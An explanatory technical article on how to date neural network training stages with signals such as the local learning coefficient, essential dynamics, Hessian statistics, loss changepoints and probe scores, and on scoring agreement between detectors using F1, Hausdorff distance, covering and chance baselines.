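# Do different signals agree on when a neural network's training stages begin and end?

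## Training stages and the signals used to date them

At each step of a neural network's training, an algorithm, usually a form of stochastic gradient descent, makes small changes to the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) to reduce the loss, a measure of its errors on a batch of data. This procedure stays the same throughout training, but the network often changes unevenly. For example, a small language model may spend its first few hundred steps learning which word fragments tend to follow which, and only much later develop the attention patterns that let it repeat a phrase from earlier in a text. A training stage is a stretch of training in which one such kind of change occurs. A stage boundary is the training step at which one stage ends and the next begins.

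According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of AI systems, the main reason to locate stage boundaries is that many properties of a finished network are hard to analyse from its final weights, and the process that formed those properties may be easier to follow. Researchers in developmental interpretability, the field that studies this process, ask which stages come before a given mechanism appears and whether new abilities arrive through abrupt transitions. They borrow the idea of stages from biology. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe how cells of one type pass through recognisable stages that end in common milestones, and suggest that networks might do the same.

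Researchers infer the boundaries between training stages from saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints. They compute some quantity, the signal, at each checkpoint and look for a feature in the resulting curve. A detector combines a signal with a rule that turns its curve into a list of dates. A testbed is a model and training run on which researchers compare several detectors. Five kinds of detector are relevant here, and they use very different measurements.

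### The local learning coefficient

A loss landscape treats the loss at each possible setting of the weights as a height. Near a good solution, the weights can usually move in many directions with little or no rise in the loss, and a landscape with many such directions is called degenerate. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate the landscape is around the current weights, with lower values meaning more degeneracy. It comes from singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models with degenerate loss landscapes. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined the local version and gave a practical way to estimate it.

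The definition works by measuring volume. Take a local minimum w₀ of the loss and a small ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of all weight settings in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and the exponent λ is the LLC. In the common case m = 1 the volume is simply proportional to ε^λ. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two losses in two weights. For w₁² + w₂² the exponent is 1, so a tolerance sixteen times stricter leaves one sixteenth of the area. For w₁²w₂⁴ the exponent is 1/4, and the same tightening only halves the area. The LLC also has a reading in bits: it is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the permitted error halves. That is why researchers treat it as a measure of the network's complexity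 as well.

No one can measure such a volume directly in a space of millions of weights. Lau and colleagues go through a quantity called the free energy, which is low when a Bayesian posterior puts a lot of probability near w₀. With n data points and average loss L, the local free energy is approximately nL(w₀) + λ log n. Subtracting the first term and dividing by log n would give λ, but the free energy is itself intractable. They therefore replace it with an average of nL over weights near w₀, which has the same leading terms. The estimator that results is

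λ̂ = nβ · [average of L(w) − L(w₀)], with β = 1/log n

where the average runs over weights w drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²). The γ term acts like a spring that holds the samples near the checkpoint. In the gloss of *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), the bracket is the typical change in loss under perturbations that are likely in the neighbourhood. If nudging the weights hardly hurts the loss, the estimate is low.

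Researchers draw the samples with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each SGLD step follows the gradient of the loss on a small batch, adds random noise and applies the pull of the spring. This takes considerable compute. The revised version of the Hoogland study, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), reports 20 sampling chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint for a two-layer language model of about 3 million weights, and around 200 GPU hours in all.

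The sampler also needs tuning. Steps that are too large make the estimate blow up, and steps that are too small leave it short of its final value. If the spring is too weak, the chain can drift to a region of lower loss, and the estimate may then turn negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the sampler needed tuning before it was numerically stable. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on scale and settings within one network. Sampler settings carried over from another configuration gave 157 ± 57 for the whole model. A version restricted to one block of the network gave 147 ± 2, and the estimate for a single inactive unit was negative. The whole-model error bar, about a third of the estimate, would hide most stage boundaries. The whole-model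 LLC can be a good dating signal, but only after someone has checked the sampler on the network being studied.

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is not at one, so one would expect the sampling chains to move toward lower loss. Lau and colleagues tested the estimator at constructed minima and at trained weights, and it recovered the right coefficient in both cases. Hoogland and colleagues applied it at every checkpoint and obtained stable estimates as long as the spring that pulls the chains back toward the checkpoint's weights was strong enough. They have no theory for why this works, but they suggest that the estimator may return the LLC of some other landscape, one in which the current weights are at a critical point (where the gradient is zero). The shape of the LLC curve is therefore more reliable than its height for dating stages, and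 the usual rule uses only the shape.

Hoogland and colleagues place stage boundaries at plateaus in the local learning coefficient (LLC). They fit a lightly smoothed curve to the LLC estimates using a Gaussian process, then take its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step t, because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. A boundary is a checkpoint where this slope is zero, which is easy to find at a peak or trough. Where the LLC pauses and then continues in the same direction, the slope may never quite reach zero, so the rule also accepts a point where the absolute slope has a local minimum and is below a set tolerance. The result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of t or log t, and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, the procedure requires no further judgement. The slope in log t is the slope in t multiplied by t, so on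 a given smoothed curve both are exactly zero at the same steps, and the choice between them can only move, add or remove near-plateaus.

The free energy formula motivates the use of LLC plateaus to date stages. As the number of samples n grows, the loss term gains weight relative to the LLC term, and at some critical n the posterior can jump from a region of higher loss and lower LLC to one of lower loss and higher LLC. If training resembles this process, the LLC plateaus while the network stays in one region before moving to the next. This is an analogy, and the standard argument does not cover stages in which the LLC falls, as it does in some of those Hoogland and colleagues found.

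### Essential dynamics

Essential dynamics (ED), a name borrowed from the study of moving molecules, tracks a network's outputs rather than its weights. Hoogland and colleagues record the outputs on a fixed set of inputs at each checkpoint and combine them into one vector per checkpoint. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions along which these vectors vary most. Plotted along the top three directions and smoothed, the training run becomes a curve. In both of the transformers they studied, these three directions accounted for 78% of the variance, so the curve leaves out the other 22%.

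Dates come from the geometry of this curve. Plotting the components in pairs gives three flat curves, and two kinds of feature count:

- A cusp is a point where the first and second derivatives of the flat curve both vanish. In practice it looks like a sharp turn.
- A vertex is a point where the curve behaves for a while as if it were orbiting a fixed centre. Formally, the first three derivatives of its squared distance from that centre are all zero.

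To find vertices, the researchers draw the circle that best fits the curve at each point and trace the path of the circles' centres. The curve has a vertex wherever that path has a cusp.

A turn in one plot is weak evidence of a stage boundary, because the PCA of a random walk also produces smooth turning curves. ED therefore dates each boundary by a form, a training step where the plot of every pair of leading components has a cusp or vertex and the centres all fit together as projections of one point. That point is a set of outputs, so researchers can inspect it to see what kind of function the training trajectory was circling.

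Hoogland and colleagues give a toy explanation of how a form could arise. Suppose the network can quickly learn a crude heuristic for some inputs, while everything else takes longer. The network approaches the heuristic until it has nothing more to gain from it. At that moment its distance from the heuristic stops changing, and the curve has a vertex. The total loss keeps falling because the network is still learning on the other inputs. In this account, a form can arise without a plateau in the loss or a true critical point of the loss landscape. ED and the loss curve could therefore disagree about a boundary without either measurement being faulty.

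### Hessian statistics

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along different directions. Researchers usually track the trace, which is the sum of all eigenvalues, and the few largest eigenvalues, which describe the steepest directions. Hoogland and colleagues estimated both with the PyHessian library on a batch of 1,024 samples. The natural way to date a stage boundary from these curves is to find where one turns from rising to falling or back. Hoogland and colleagues describe no smoothing or threshold for finding these turns that is comparable to their LLC rule, so a Hessian date depends more on the reader's judgment.

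The toy losses below show the difference between curvature and degeneracy, which are easy to confuse because both seem to describe how flat the landscape is. The LLC values are the exact ones given by Hoogland and colleagues, and the Hessian columns come from differentiating each loss twice at the origin.

| Loss | Weights | LLC | Hessian eigenvalues | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² + w₃² | 3 | 3/2 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
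| 100w₁² + w₂² + w₃² | 3 | 3/2 | 200, 2, 2 | 204 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 3 (w₃ unused) | 1 | 2, 2, 0 | 4 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ | 3 | 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 2 | 1/2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 2 | 1/4 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The top two rows differ only in steepness. The Hessian trace rises from 6 to 204, but the LLC stays the same because each quadratic direction contributes 1/2 however steep it is. In the bottom two rows, all second derivatives are zero at the origin, so no Hessian statistic can tell the rows apart, even though one LLC is twice the other.

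When a loss is a sum of separate terms, a direction in which it grows as the power 2k adds 1/(2k) to the LLC. *Measuring Dead Directions* also uses this per-direction coefficient. A quadratic direction adds 1/2, a quartic one 1/4 and a completely flat one nothing. The Hessian is zero in both the quartic and the flat directions, so if a network stops using a weight that had a quartic effect, the LLC falls by 1/4 but the Hessian at that point does not change.

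In a real network, a few very steep directions also dominate the trace and the top eigenvalues, so changes among the many nearly flat directions barely affect either. Hoogland and colleagues give this as the reason that the Hessian statistics revealed only one of four LLC boundaries in a small transformer trained on regression problems. The toy losses do not show that these statistics must miss every boundary. A stage that sharpens or flattens the steep directions should appear in them, possibly more clearly than in the LLC.

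### The loss curve

The loss is the easiest signal to obtain, since every training run records it. A loss changepoint is a step at which the statistical behaviour of the curve changes, most often its slope. *Interpreting the predictions of neural network classification* (2026) gives an example from a small classifier. The loss falls steeply up to epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then more gently until epoch 450, and then levels off. During the gentle phase it still drops from 0.5 to about 0.15. The paper also gives independent reason to think that something real happened in that phase. It tracks the Taylor coefficients of the network's output, which describe how the output responds to small changes in the input, and the picture they formed after 120 epochs had changed completely by epoch 500.

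Such breaks can be found by eye on a graph or by a program. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the test loss with the same Gaussian-process method as the LLC and plotted the slope of the loss, so the same method can be used for both signals. Because the loss is an average over all the data, it can keep falling smoothly while one part of the network reorganises. In their language model, the test loss has no clear plateaus.

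### Probe scores

The remaining kind of detector relies on a guess about what the network is learning. A probe score measures how well a simple readout recovers a chosen property from the network's internal activations or attention. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, are a common target. Hoogland and colleagues compute a previous-token score, the share of attention that a head gives to the token (a word or word fragment) just before the current one. They average it over 10,000 random sequences so that ordinary language statistics cannot inflate it. Their prefix-matching score similarly measures how much attention a head gives, when a token appears for the second time, to the place where it first appeared.

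They also track scores that depend only on the network's predictions. The bigram score is the cross-entropy between the predictions and the frequencies with which one token follows another in the training data. The in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, and it becomes more negative as the network makes better use of earlier tokens. The n-gram score divides the loss on ordinary text by the loss on a list of common token sequences, so that a general improvement in the use of context is not mistaken for memorisation of phrases.

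Researchers use different rules to get a date from a score. Some take the point where the score begins to rise, or where it reaches its best value. Others set cut-offs in advance. *The Order Is The Message* (2026), for example, uses accuracy thresholds to label each step of a run as one of five phases, from "pre" to "converged". *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) shows that accuracy on single problems climbs along an S-shaped curve and that its variance peaks during the climb. The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome with success rate p is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, so a date taken from such a peak marks the middle of the rise.

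Scores of this kind are easy to interpret because the researcher knows what they measure, but for the same reason they cannot detect a change that nobody thought to look for. The LLC and ED can flag the date of a change without any prior idea of what is changing, but someone then has to find out what it was.

### What each date marks

The five rules do not all date the same event.

| Detector | Usual rule | Event at the date |
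|---|---|---|
| LLC | Slope near zero in log time | A pause between two periods of change |
| Essential dynamics | Cusp or vertex in every pair of components | A turn in the path of the outputs |
| Hessian statistics | Peak or trough of trace or top eigenvalues | A reversal in curvature |
| Loss changepoint | Change of slope | Start or end of a fast descent |
| Probe score | Cut-off, steepest point or best value | Onset, midpoint or completion of one structure |

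Two perfect detectors can therefore give different dates for the same transition. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 along a smooth, noiseless S-curve centred on step 10,000, 1/(1 + exp(−(t − 10,000)/1,000)). A rule that marks the onset at 5% gives step 7,056, a midpoint rule gives 10,000, and a completion rule at 95% gives 12,944. The earliest and latest dates are nearly 5,900 steps apart, yet all three are correct because each rule marks a different point on the curve. If the LLC rose along the same curve, the plateau rule would put one boundary before the rise and another after it, and none at step 10,000. A gap between two detectors' dates is evidence that one signal leads or lags the other only after allowing for what each rule marks.

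Papers also differ on where they place the boundaries between stages. Hoogland and colleagues call the periods of change stages and put the boundaries on the plateaus between them, at milestones where some structure has finished forming. Other work on the same coefficient calls the plateaus phases and the rapid changes between them transitions. If the changes are very short, the two conventions give almost the same dates. For a change that takes up a large part of training, the first convention gives two dates, one at each end, and the second gives a single date in the middle.

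### A small autoencoder in which loss and LLC step together

The simplest known case of agreement treats plateaus as phases. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The network compresses six input features, only one of which is active at a time, into two hidden dimensions. It has just 18 adjustable numbers, which make up six two-dimensional weight vectors and six offsets called biases. When the weight vectors are drawn as arrows in a plane, their tips tend to settle into regular polygons. A square represents four of the features well, a pentagon five and a hexagon all six.

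The network is small enough to analyze exactly. Chen and colleagues derived a closed-form expression for the loss and proved that these polygons are critical points of it. They also calculated the exact LLC for some of the polygons, which makes this one of the few testbeds where LLC estimates can be checked against exact values.

| Arrangement | Loss | Exact LLC | Estimated LLC (standard deviation) |
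|---|---|---|---|
| Square, one spare bias positive | 0.10417 | not known | 5.8 (1.5) |
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| Pentagon, spare bias positive | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

In the pentagon, the sixth feature is unused, so its two weights and its bias can vary freely within limits. All three are fixed in the hexagon, and each direction that stops being free adds 1/2, which accounts for the step from 7 to 8.5.

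The researchers trained each network for 4,500 epochs on 1,000 samples, with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. They started each run near a square, with a little random noise added, so that the network would pass through several high-loss arrangements early on. They estimated the LLC every 30 epochs and smoothed it over six estimates. In the typical run shown in the paper, the network goes from a square with one inactive corner to a full square and then to a pentagon. The loss falls in steps, with a plateau between drops, and the LLC jumps up at each drop. The paper calls the two curves "opposing staircases".

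The match looks convincing by eye, but Chen and colleagues list no dates for the steps and compute no score for their agreement. The smoothing window spans 180 epochs, or 4% of the run, so a lead or lag much shorter than that would not show in the curves. Their appendix includes only the runs, out of 30 random seeds, that had a transition between critical points. The LLC estimate jumped in every transition, which is good evidence that the LLC responds to steps in the loss, but weaker evidence on whether it ever jumps while the loss stays level.

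The absolute LLC values in these curves are also unreliable in places. The curves used one sampler setting for the whole run, and the estimates went negative at the most degenerate arrangements because the sampling chains escaped to regions of lower loss. The estimates in the table came from a more careful procedure that used hand-chosen step sizes for each group of critical points, ran chains of 10,000 steps, and removed any chain with more than 5% of its samples below the critical point's loss. The uniform setting still gave lower estimates for more degenerate arrangements, and this correct ordering is enough to show a staircase.

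The loss and the LLC agree because on a plateau the network sits close to a true critical point, and both are fixed properties of that point. When the network moves to another critical point, both signals change. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 400 runs from scattered positions and trained them for 5,000 epochs. The plateaus again occurred at the loss values of the arrangements they had classified, and arrangements with lower loss had higher estimated LLCs.

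Even in this tiny network, the loss and the LLC can change separately. The pentagon with a positive spare bias and the hexagon have the same exact LLC, 8.5, but different losses, so a direct move from one to the other would change the loss without lastingly changing the LLC. That move did not occur in the runs. Neither did the move from pentagon to hexagon, although the free energy formula predicts it for a Bayesian learner at about 600 data points, and sampling from the posterior confirmed it between 600 and 700. The theory behind the LLC rule can therefore be right about Bayesian learning and still predict a transition that gradient descent does not make in practice.

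*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), a follow-up, finds the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. An agent learns to find the shortest path across a small grid. The paper measures performance by regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, and defines a phase as a period of roughly constant regret. The LLC held a consistent level during phase 1, at 28.4 ± 5.7 across 25 seeds, so performance and the LLC again plateaued together. Both of these testbeds are small enough for the network to stay at one solution before it finds the next. The language model of Hoogland and colleagues never does this, and the plateaus in its LLC curve have no matching plateaus in its loss curve.

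## How to score whether two lists of dates match

The steps in the autoencoder's loss and LLC line up well enough to see on a graph. In larger networks, two detectors often give dates thousands of steps apart, and someone has to decide how large a gap still counts as agreement. Statisticians have studied this problem in changepoint detection, the search for points where a time series changes abruptly. They usually score a detection program by comparing its dates with a reference list. Stage detectors have no reference list because nobody knows the true boundaries. Most of the same scores still work for comparing two lists when neither is known to be correct.

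The regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues is a good worked example. It has about 50,000 weights and learns to predict the next output of a random linear function from a few input-output pairs. Over 500,000 training steps, the LLC rule gave four stage boundaries and essential dynamics gave four forms. The study lists both sets of dates but doesn't score the match, so the scores below are calculated from the published dates.

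| LLC boundary | ED form | Offset (ED minus LLC) | Ratio of the later date to the earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,500 | +1,500 | 2.50 |
| 40,000 | 34,500 | −5,500 | 1.16 |
| 126,000 | 106,100 | −19,900 | 1.19 |
| 320,000 | 168,900 | −151,100 | 1.89 |

### Matching within a tolerance window

The most common score counts two dates as a match if they differ by no more than a set tolerance. Each date can belong to only one match. Otherwise, a detector could place five dates around one boundary and get credit for all five.

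Suppose detector A gives a dates, detector B gives b dates, and m pairs match. Treating B as the reference, precision is the share of A's dates that match, m/a, and recall is the share of B's dates that A found, m/b. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2m / (a + b)

F1 suits a comparison without a reference list because swapping the detectors swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. Plain accuracy would be useless here because very few training steps are boundaries, so a detector that never reported one would be right nearly all the time.

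When each list has four dates and m of them match, precision, recall and F1 all equal m/4. They differ when the lists have different lengths. In the same run, the Hessian statistics have turning points at about steps 20,000 and 120,000. Within a factor of 1.2, only the later one matches an LLC boundary, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/4 and F1 is 0.33. Within a factor of 2, the turning point at 20,000 also just matches the boundary at 40,000, and F1 doubles to 0.67. Hoogland and colleagues credit the Hessian statistics with two of the four LLC boundaries in the first version of their study, but only one in the revised version. They report the same turning points in both versions and state no tolerance in either.

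How the dates are paired can also change the count. The form at 168,900 is within a factor of 2 of two LLC boundaries, 126,000 and 320,000, and is closer to 126,000. If a program pairs it with 126,000 first, the form at 106,100 has no partner left and the total falls from three matches to two. Pairing the closest dates first avoids this here, as does choosing the pairing with the most matches. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) requires the margin to be smaller than the smallest spacing between reference dates. To keep the windows from overlapping, the margin must be limited to half that spacing. For the LLC boundaries, this limit is 19,500 steps, or a factor of 1.59.

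Changepoint researchers have not agreed on a tolerance. *ClaSP* (2022) uses 1% of the length of the series, and *SCAN* (2026) uses 10 samples whatever the length. *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (van den Burg and Williams, 2020) compares 14 methods and allows 5 samples on series that average 328, or about 1.5%. On the regression run, a tolerance of 1% (5,000 steps) gives one match, and 1.5% (about 7,600 steps) gives two.

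The method that van den Burg and Williams use for several human annotators can also be used to compare more than two detectors. They measure precision against all the annotators' dates combined, and average the recall computed for each annotator separately. The averaging stops a detector from scoring well just by agreeing with whoever marked the most dates. However, high precision is easier to reach as the combined list grows, so it is weaker evidence of agreement with six detectors than with two.

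### Steps or ratios

A window can be a fixed number of steps or a fixed ratio. The ratio version is a fixed distance on a logarithmic time axis. The two give different answers on the regression run:

| Window | Matches | F1 | LLC boundaries matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 steps | 1 | 0.25 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 steps | 3 | 0.75 | 1,000; 40,000; 126,000 |
| Factor of 1.2 | 2 | 0.50 | 40,000; 126,000 |
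| Factor of 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 40,000; 126,000; 320,000 |

The two wider windows have the same F1 but leave different boundaries unmatched. The window measured in steps misses the last boundary, where the dates are 151,100 steps apart, and the window measured as a ratio misses the first, where the ED date is two and a half times the LLC date.

Hoogland and colleagues treat the forms as support for the boundaries at steps 1,000, 40,000 and 126,000, and the form at step 168,900 as a sign of a possible extra substage. A window of 20,000 steps reproduces this reading exactly. No ratio window can, because one wide enough to match the boundary at 1,000 with the form at 2,500 also matches the boundary at 320,000 with the form at 168,900. So the study finds its LLC boundaries in log time but, in effect, matches them to forms in ordinary steps.

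Neither a fixed number of steps nor a fixed ratio works well as the matching window for the whole run. A window of 20,000 steps on either side of the boundary at step 1,000 covers everything from the start of training to step 21,000, so a match there is weak evidence of agreement. A factor of 1.2 on either side of step 320,000 spans about 117,000 steps, nearly a quarter of the run. Ratios are the better default when the detector works in log time, as the LLC rule does, but a careful comparison reports both. With the widest windows that do not overlap, each method gives two matches, and only the boundary at step 40,000 matches under both.

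Small changes in the window also matter. The gap at 126,000 is 19,900 steps, only 100 inside a 20,000-step window, and the LLC date appears to be rounded to the nearest thousand. A factor of 1.15 instead of 1.2 would leave no matches. *TSB-SEG* (2026), a benchmark for methods that divide time series into segments, criticises F1 for these jumps, since a date just outside the margin scores nothing. It also lists a Gaussian version of F1. A softer score could give each pair a weight that falls along a bell curve as its gap grows. With a standard deviation of a factor of 1.2, the pairs at 40,000 and 126,000 would score 0.72 and 0.64, the other two almost nothing, and the average over the four pairs would be 0.34.

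F1 also doesn't measure the size of errors inside the window. *Toward Interpretable Evaluation Measures for Time Series Segmentation* (2025) gives two cases that both score a perfect 1, although one has a larger error. Plotting the number of matches against the width of the window shows both problems. On the regression run, the count rises at window widths of 1,500, 5,500, 19,900 and 151,100 steps, or at factors of 1.16, 1.19, 1.89 and 2.5.

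### Scores for distance and overlap

The Hausdorff distance, which needs no window, is the largest gap between a date in either list and the nearest date in the other. It is zero only if the lists are identical. On the regression run, it is 151,100 steps, from the boundary at step 320,000. Measured as a ratio, it is a factor of 2.5, from the boundary at step 1,000.

This score is useful for testing a claim that every boundary agrees, because a single stray date is enough to make the score poor. For the same reason, it doesn't measure how closely the remaining dates match. Van den Burg and Williams leave it out of their comparison because a maximum can obscure how well a method performs when the method reports many false positives. Two dates can also share the same nearest neighbour, so the score does not check that the boundaries correspond one to one.

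Overlap scores compare the stages between the dates. The covering score takes each stage in one list, finds the stage in the other list that overlaps it best, and averages the overlaps by length:

C = (1/T) · Σ |A| · max |A ∩ A′| / |A ∪ A′|

T is the length of the run, A ranges over the stages in one list, and A′ ranges over those in the other. For example, the LLC stage from step 40,000 to 126,000 overlaps best with the ED stage from step 34,500 to 106,100. They share 66,100 steps and together span 91,500, so the overlap is 0.72.

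The Rand index is the share of all pairs of training steps on which the two lists agree. The lists agree on a pair if both put the two steps in the same stage or both put them in different stages.

| Score for LLC and ED | In steps | In log time from step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff distance | 151,100 steps | Factor of 2.5 |
| Covering of LLC stages by ED stages | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| The same covering if ED had found no boundaries | 0.32 | 0.29 |
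| Rand index | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Both overlap scores give long stages the most weight. Measured in steps, the stage before the boundary at step 1,000 is 0.2% of the run, so missing that boundary would barely change a detector's score. In log time, the same stage takes up 27% of the axis if the axis starts at step 100, and 53% if it starts at step 1. Anyone who reports an overlap score in log time therefore has to state where the axis starts.

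Van den Burg and Williams prefer covering to the Rand index, partly because Rand values tend to fall in a narrow range. However, *Toward Interpretable Evaluation Measures for Time Series Segmentation* shows that two quite different divisions of a series can have the same covering score. One-way covering also does little to penalise extra boundaries. For example, with a looser threshold, Hoogland and colleagues find four more near-plateaus in the LLC, at 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000 steps. Adding them doubles the LLC list but barely changes how well it covers the ED stages, with the score falling from 0.54 to 0.52 when measured in steps. The score for how well the ED stages cover the LLC stages falls further, from 0.54 to 0.43. *TSB-SEG* uses covering in both directions for this reason.

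Human agreement gives a rough standard for these scores. Van den Burg and Williams had five people mark each of their series, without dates or labels on the axes. When they scored each person against the other four, the median was about 0.8 for covering and 0.9 for F1. The regression run scores well below that, but the annotators all marked the same curve, while the LLC and ED measure different things. Some annotators were also unsure whether a change that lasted several time steps should be a segment of its own. Papers on training stages differ on this too.

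### Signed offsets for leads and lags

Unlike these scores, a signed offset shows which detector came first. The first table gives one for each pair. ED lags the LLC at the earliest boundary and leads it at the other three.

Averaging the offsets would be misleading. In steps, ED leads by 43,750 on average, almost entirely because of the last pair. In log time, the average lead is only about 1%, because the long lag at the start cancels the later leads. The median leads are 12,700 steps and about 15% in log time. With only four pairs, it is better to list every offset. The signs alone are weak evidence, since at least three of four fair coin tosses land the same way 62.5% of the time.

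The tolerance window also limits how long a measured lead can be. If two dates must be within a factor of 1.2 to count as a pair, a detector that reliably gave an earlier warning than that would appear to have missed the boundary. For a study of leads, it makes more sense to pair dates by their order in the run or by the structure that forms at that point, and to apply a window only afterwards.

### How many matches to expect by chance

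Many dates fall inside wide windows by chance. To see how many, suppose a detector's dates are equally likely to fall anywhere in log time between steps 100 and 500,000. This range has a log length of ln(500,000/100) = ln 5,000 ≈ 8.517.

A window that extends by a factor of 1.2 on each side of a boundary has length 2 ln 1.2 ≈ 0.365. The four windows around the LLC boundaries do not overlap, so together they cover 4 × 0.365 ≈ 1.46, or 17% of the axis.

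For a factor of 2, each full window has length 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386. The windows around 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000 overlap, and the last runs past the end of training. Together they cover 20,000 to 500,000, a length of ln 25 ≈ 3.219. Adding 1.386 for the window around 1,000 gives 4.605, or 54% of the axis.

| Window around the LLC boundaries | Chance of a hit, date uniform in log time | Chance of a hit, date uniform in steps |
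|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.2 | 17% | 36% |
| Factor of 2 | 54% | 96% |
| 5,000 steps | 52% | 7% |
| 20,000 steps | 80% | 28% |

These chances are for a single date, but a fair comparison with ED needs four random dates and one-to-one matching. For a factor of 1.2, each window covers a share q = 0.0428 of the axis. The chance that all four dates miss every window is (1 − 4q)⁴ ≈ 0.472, and the chance that they hit exactly one window is 4 · [(1 − 3q)⁴ − (1 − 4q)⁴] ≈ 0.421. That leaves about an 11% chance of two or more matches, which is what ED achieved. For a factor of 2, a similar calculation that allows for the overlaps gives a 20% chance of three or more matches. Neither result is strong evidence that the two detectors found the same boundaries.

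The agreement looks stronger on the step axis, where four dates drawn uniformly at random produce three or more matches within 20,000 steps only about 3% of the time. Two problems weaken this evidence. First, a 20,000-step window seems natural only if you already know that the third gap is 19,900 steps. Second, a date drawn uniformly in steps has less than a 0.5% chance of falling before step 2,500, so random dates almost never include an early boundary, while real detectors often find one.

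Longer lists also match more often by luck. With the four near-plateaus added, the LLC windows cover 34% of log time at a factor of 1.2 and 74% at a factor of 2. If a researcher loosens the LLC threshold until every form has a nearby match, those matches are therefore weak evidence that the signals agree.

Uniform random dates are only a starting point, because real detectors tend to spread their dates out. This is especially clear for ED, because PCA turns a random walk into smooth sine waves, which turn at regular intervals. Hoogland and colleagues recommend treating these curves as the null hypothesis for ED. A better baseline would run simulated random walks through the whole ED procedure, with the same checkpoints and smoothing, and count how often the resulting forms match the LLC dates.

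Van den Burg and Williams simulated chance agreement among their annotators and found that the annotators did significantly better than chance on most series. They also tested a method that always reports no changepoints. On series with a single variable, it reached an average F1 of 0.645, and no real method with default settings did significantly better. This is partly because many series had few changepoints, and partly because the scoring adds the first time step to every list so that precision and recall are defined even when a list is empty. Adding the first time step would also raise the F1 of the regression run at a factor of 1.2 from 0.50 to 0.60, and an ED method that found nothing would score 0.33.

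### How precisely anyone can know a date

If the tolerance window is narrower than the uncertainty in the dates, the score mostly reflects noise. Checkpoint spacing is the first limit on how precise the dates can be. For the regression run, Hoogland and colleagues saved 190 checkpoints, 100 spaced evenly over training and 90 spaced logarithmically. The evenly spaced ones are about 5,000 steps apart, so late in training a 5,000-step window covers only one interval. If each date is uncertain by half an interval either way, the ED lead of 5,500 steps at the 40,000 boundary could be anything from 500 to 10,500.

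Sparse checkpoints can also change the shape of a curve. Hoogland and colleagues see a smooth vertex in their language model's output path where Olsson and colleagues, using fewer checkpoints, had earlier found a sharp point. Logarithmic spacing makes such false corners more likely late in training, when checkpoints are many steps apart.

Smoothing removes noise but can shift a peak, merge two nearby features or erase a short one. The amount of smoothing may also vary along a run. For the language model, the kernel that smooths the ED curve widens from 50 at the start to 160 by step 30,000. If one signal leads another by less than the smoothing width, the lead may come from the smoothing alone, particularly if the two detectors use different amounts.

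Noise in the signal matters most at a plateau, where the LLC rule looks for its dates, because a small error in height near a flat peak can become a large error in time. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the LLC estimates for the regression run with different sampler seeds, the standard deviation averaged 4.2. The LLC falls by only 12.3 between its peak at step 40,000 and the next boundary at step 126,000. If this fall followed half a cosine wave in log time, the curve would still be within 4.2 of its peak at about step 63,000. A single estimate near the peak can therefore fix the date only roughly, though smoothing over several checkpoints narrows the range. Hoogland and colleagues also reuse the same sampler noise at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother, so its smoothness is a poor guide to the error in its dates. Repeating the whole curve with new noise gives a better estimate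 of that error.

The choice between t and log t affects only near-plateaus, which in this run are the boundaries at 1,000 and 126,000. In log time, the rule dates a near-plateau at the minimum of t times the absolute slope. Because t keeps growing, this product reaches its minimum while the slope is still getting flatter, so the log rule gives an earlier date than a rule in ordinary steps would. Using steps would move the boundary at 126,000 later, and a shift of just over 100 steps would break its match with the form at 106,100 in the 20,000-step window.

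A detector should report an interval for each boundary, because a single date hides the uncertainty. One way to get the interval is to rerun the dating rule on both time axes with several reasonable smoothing levels, tolerances and sampler seeds, then report the range of dates and the number of reruns in which the boundary disappeared. If a boundary disappears in half of the reruns, its interval should not count as firm evidence of a match.

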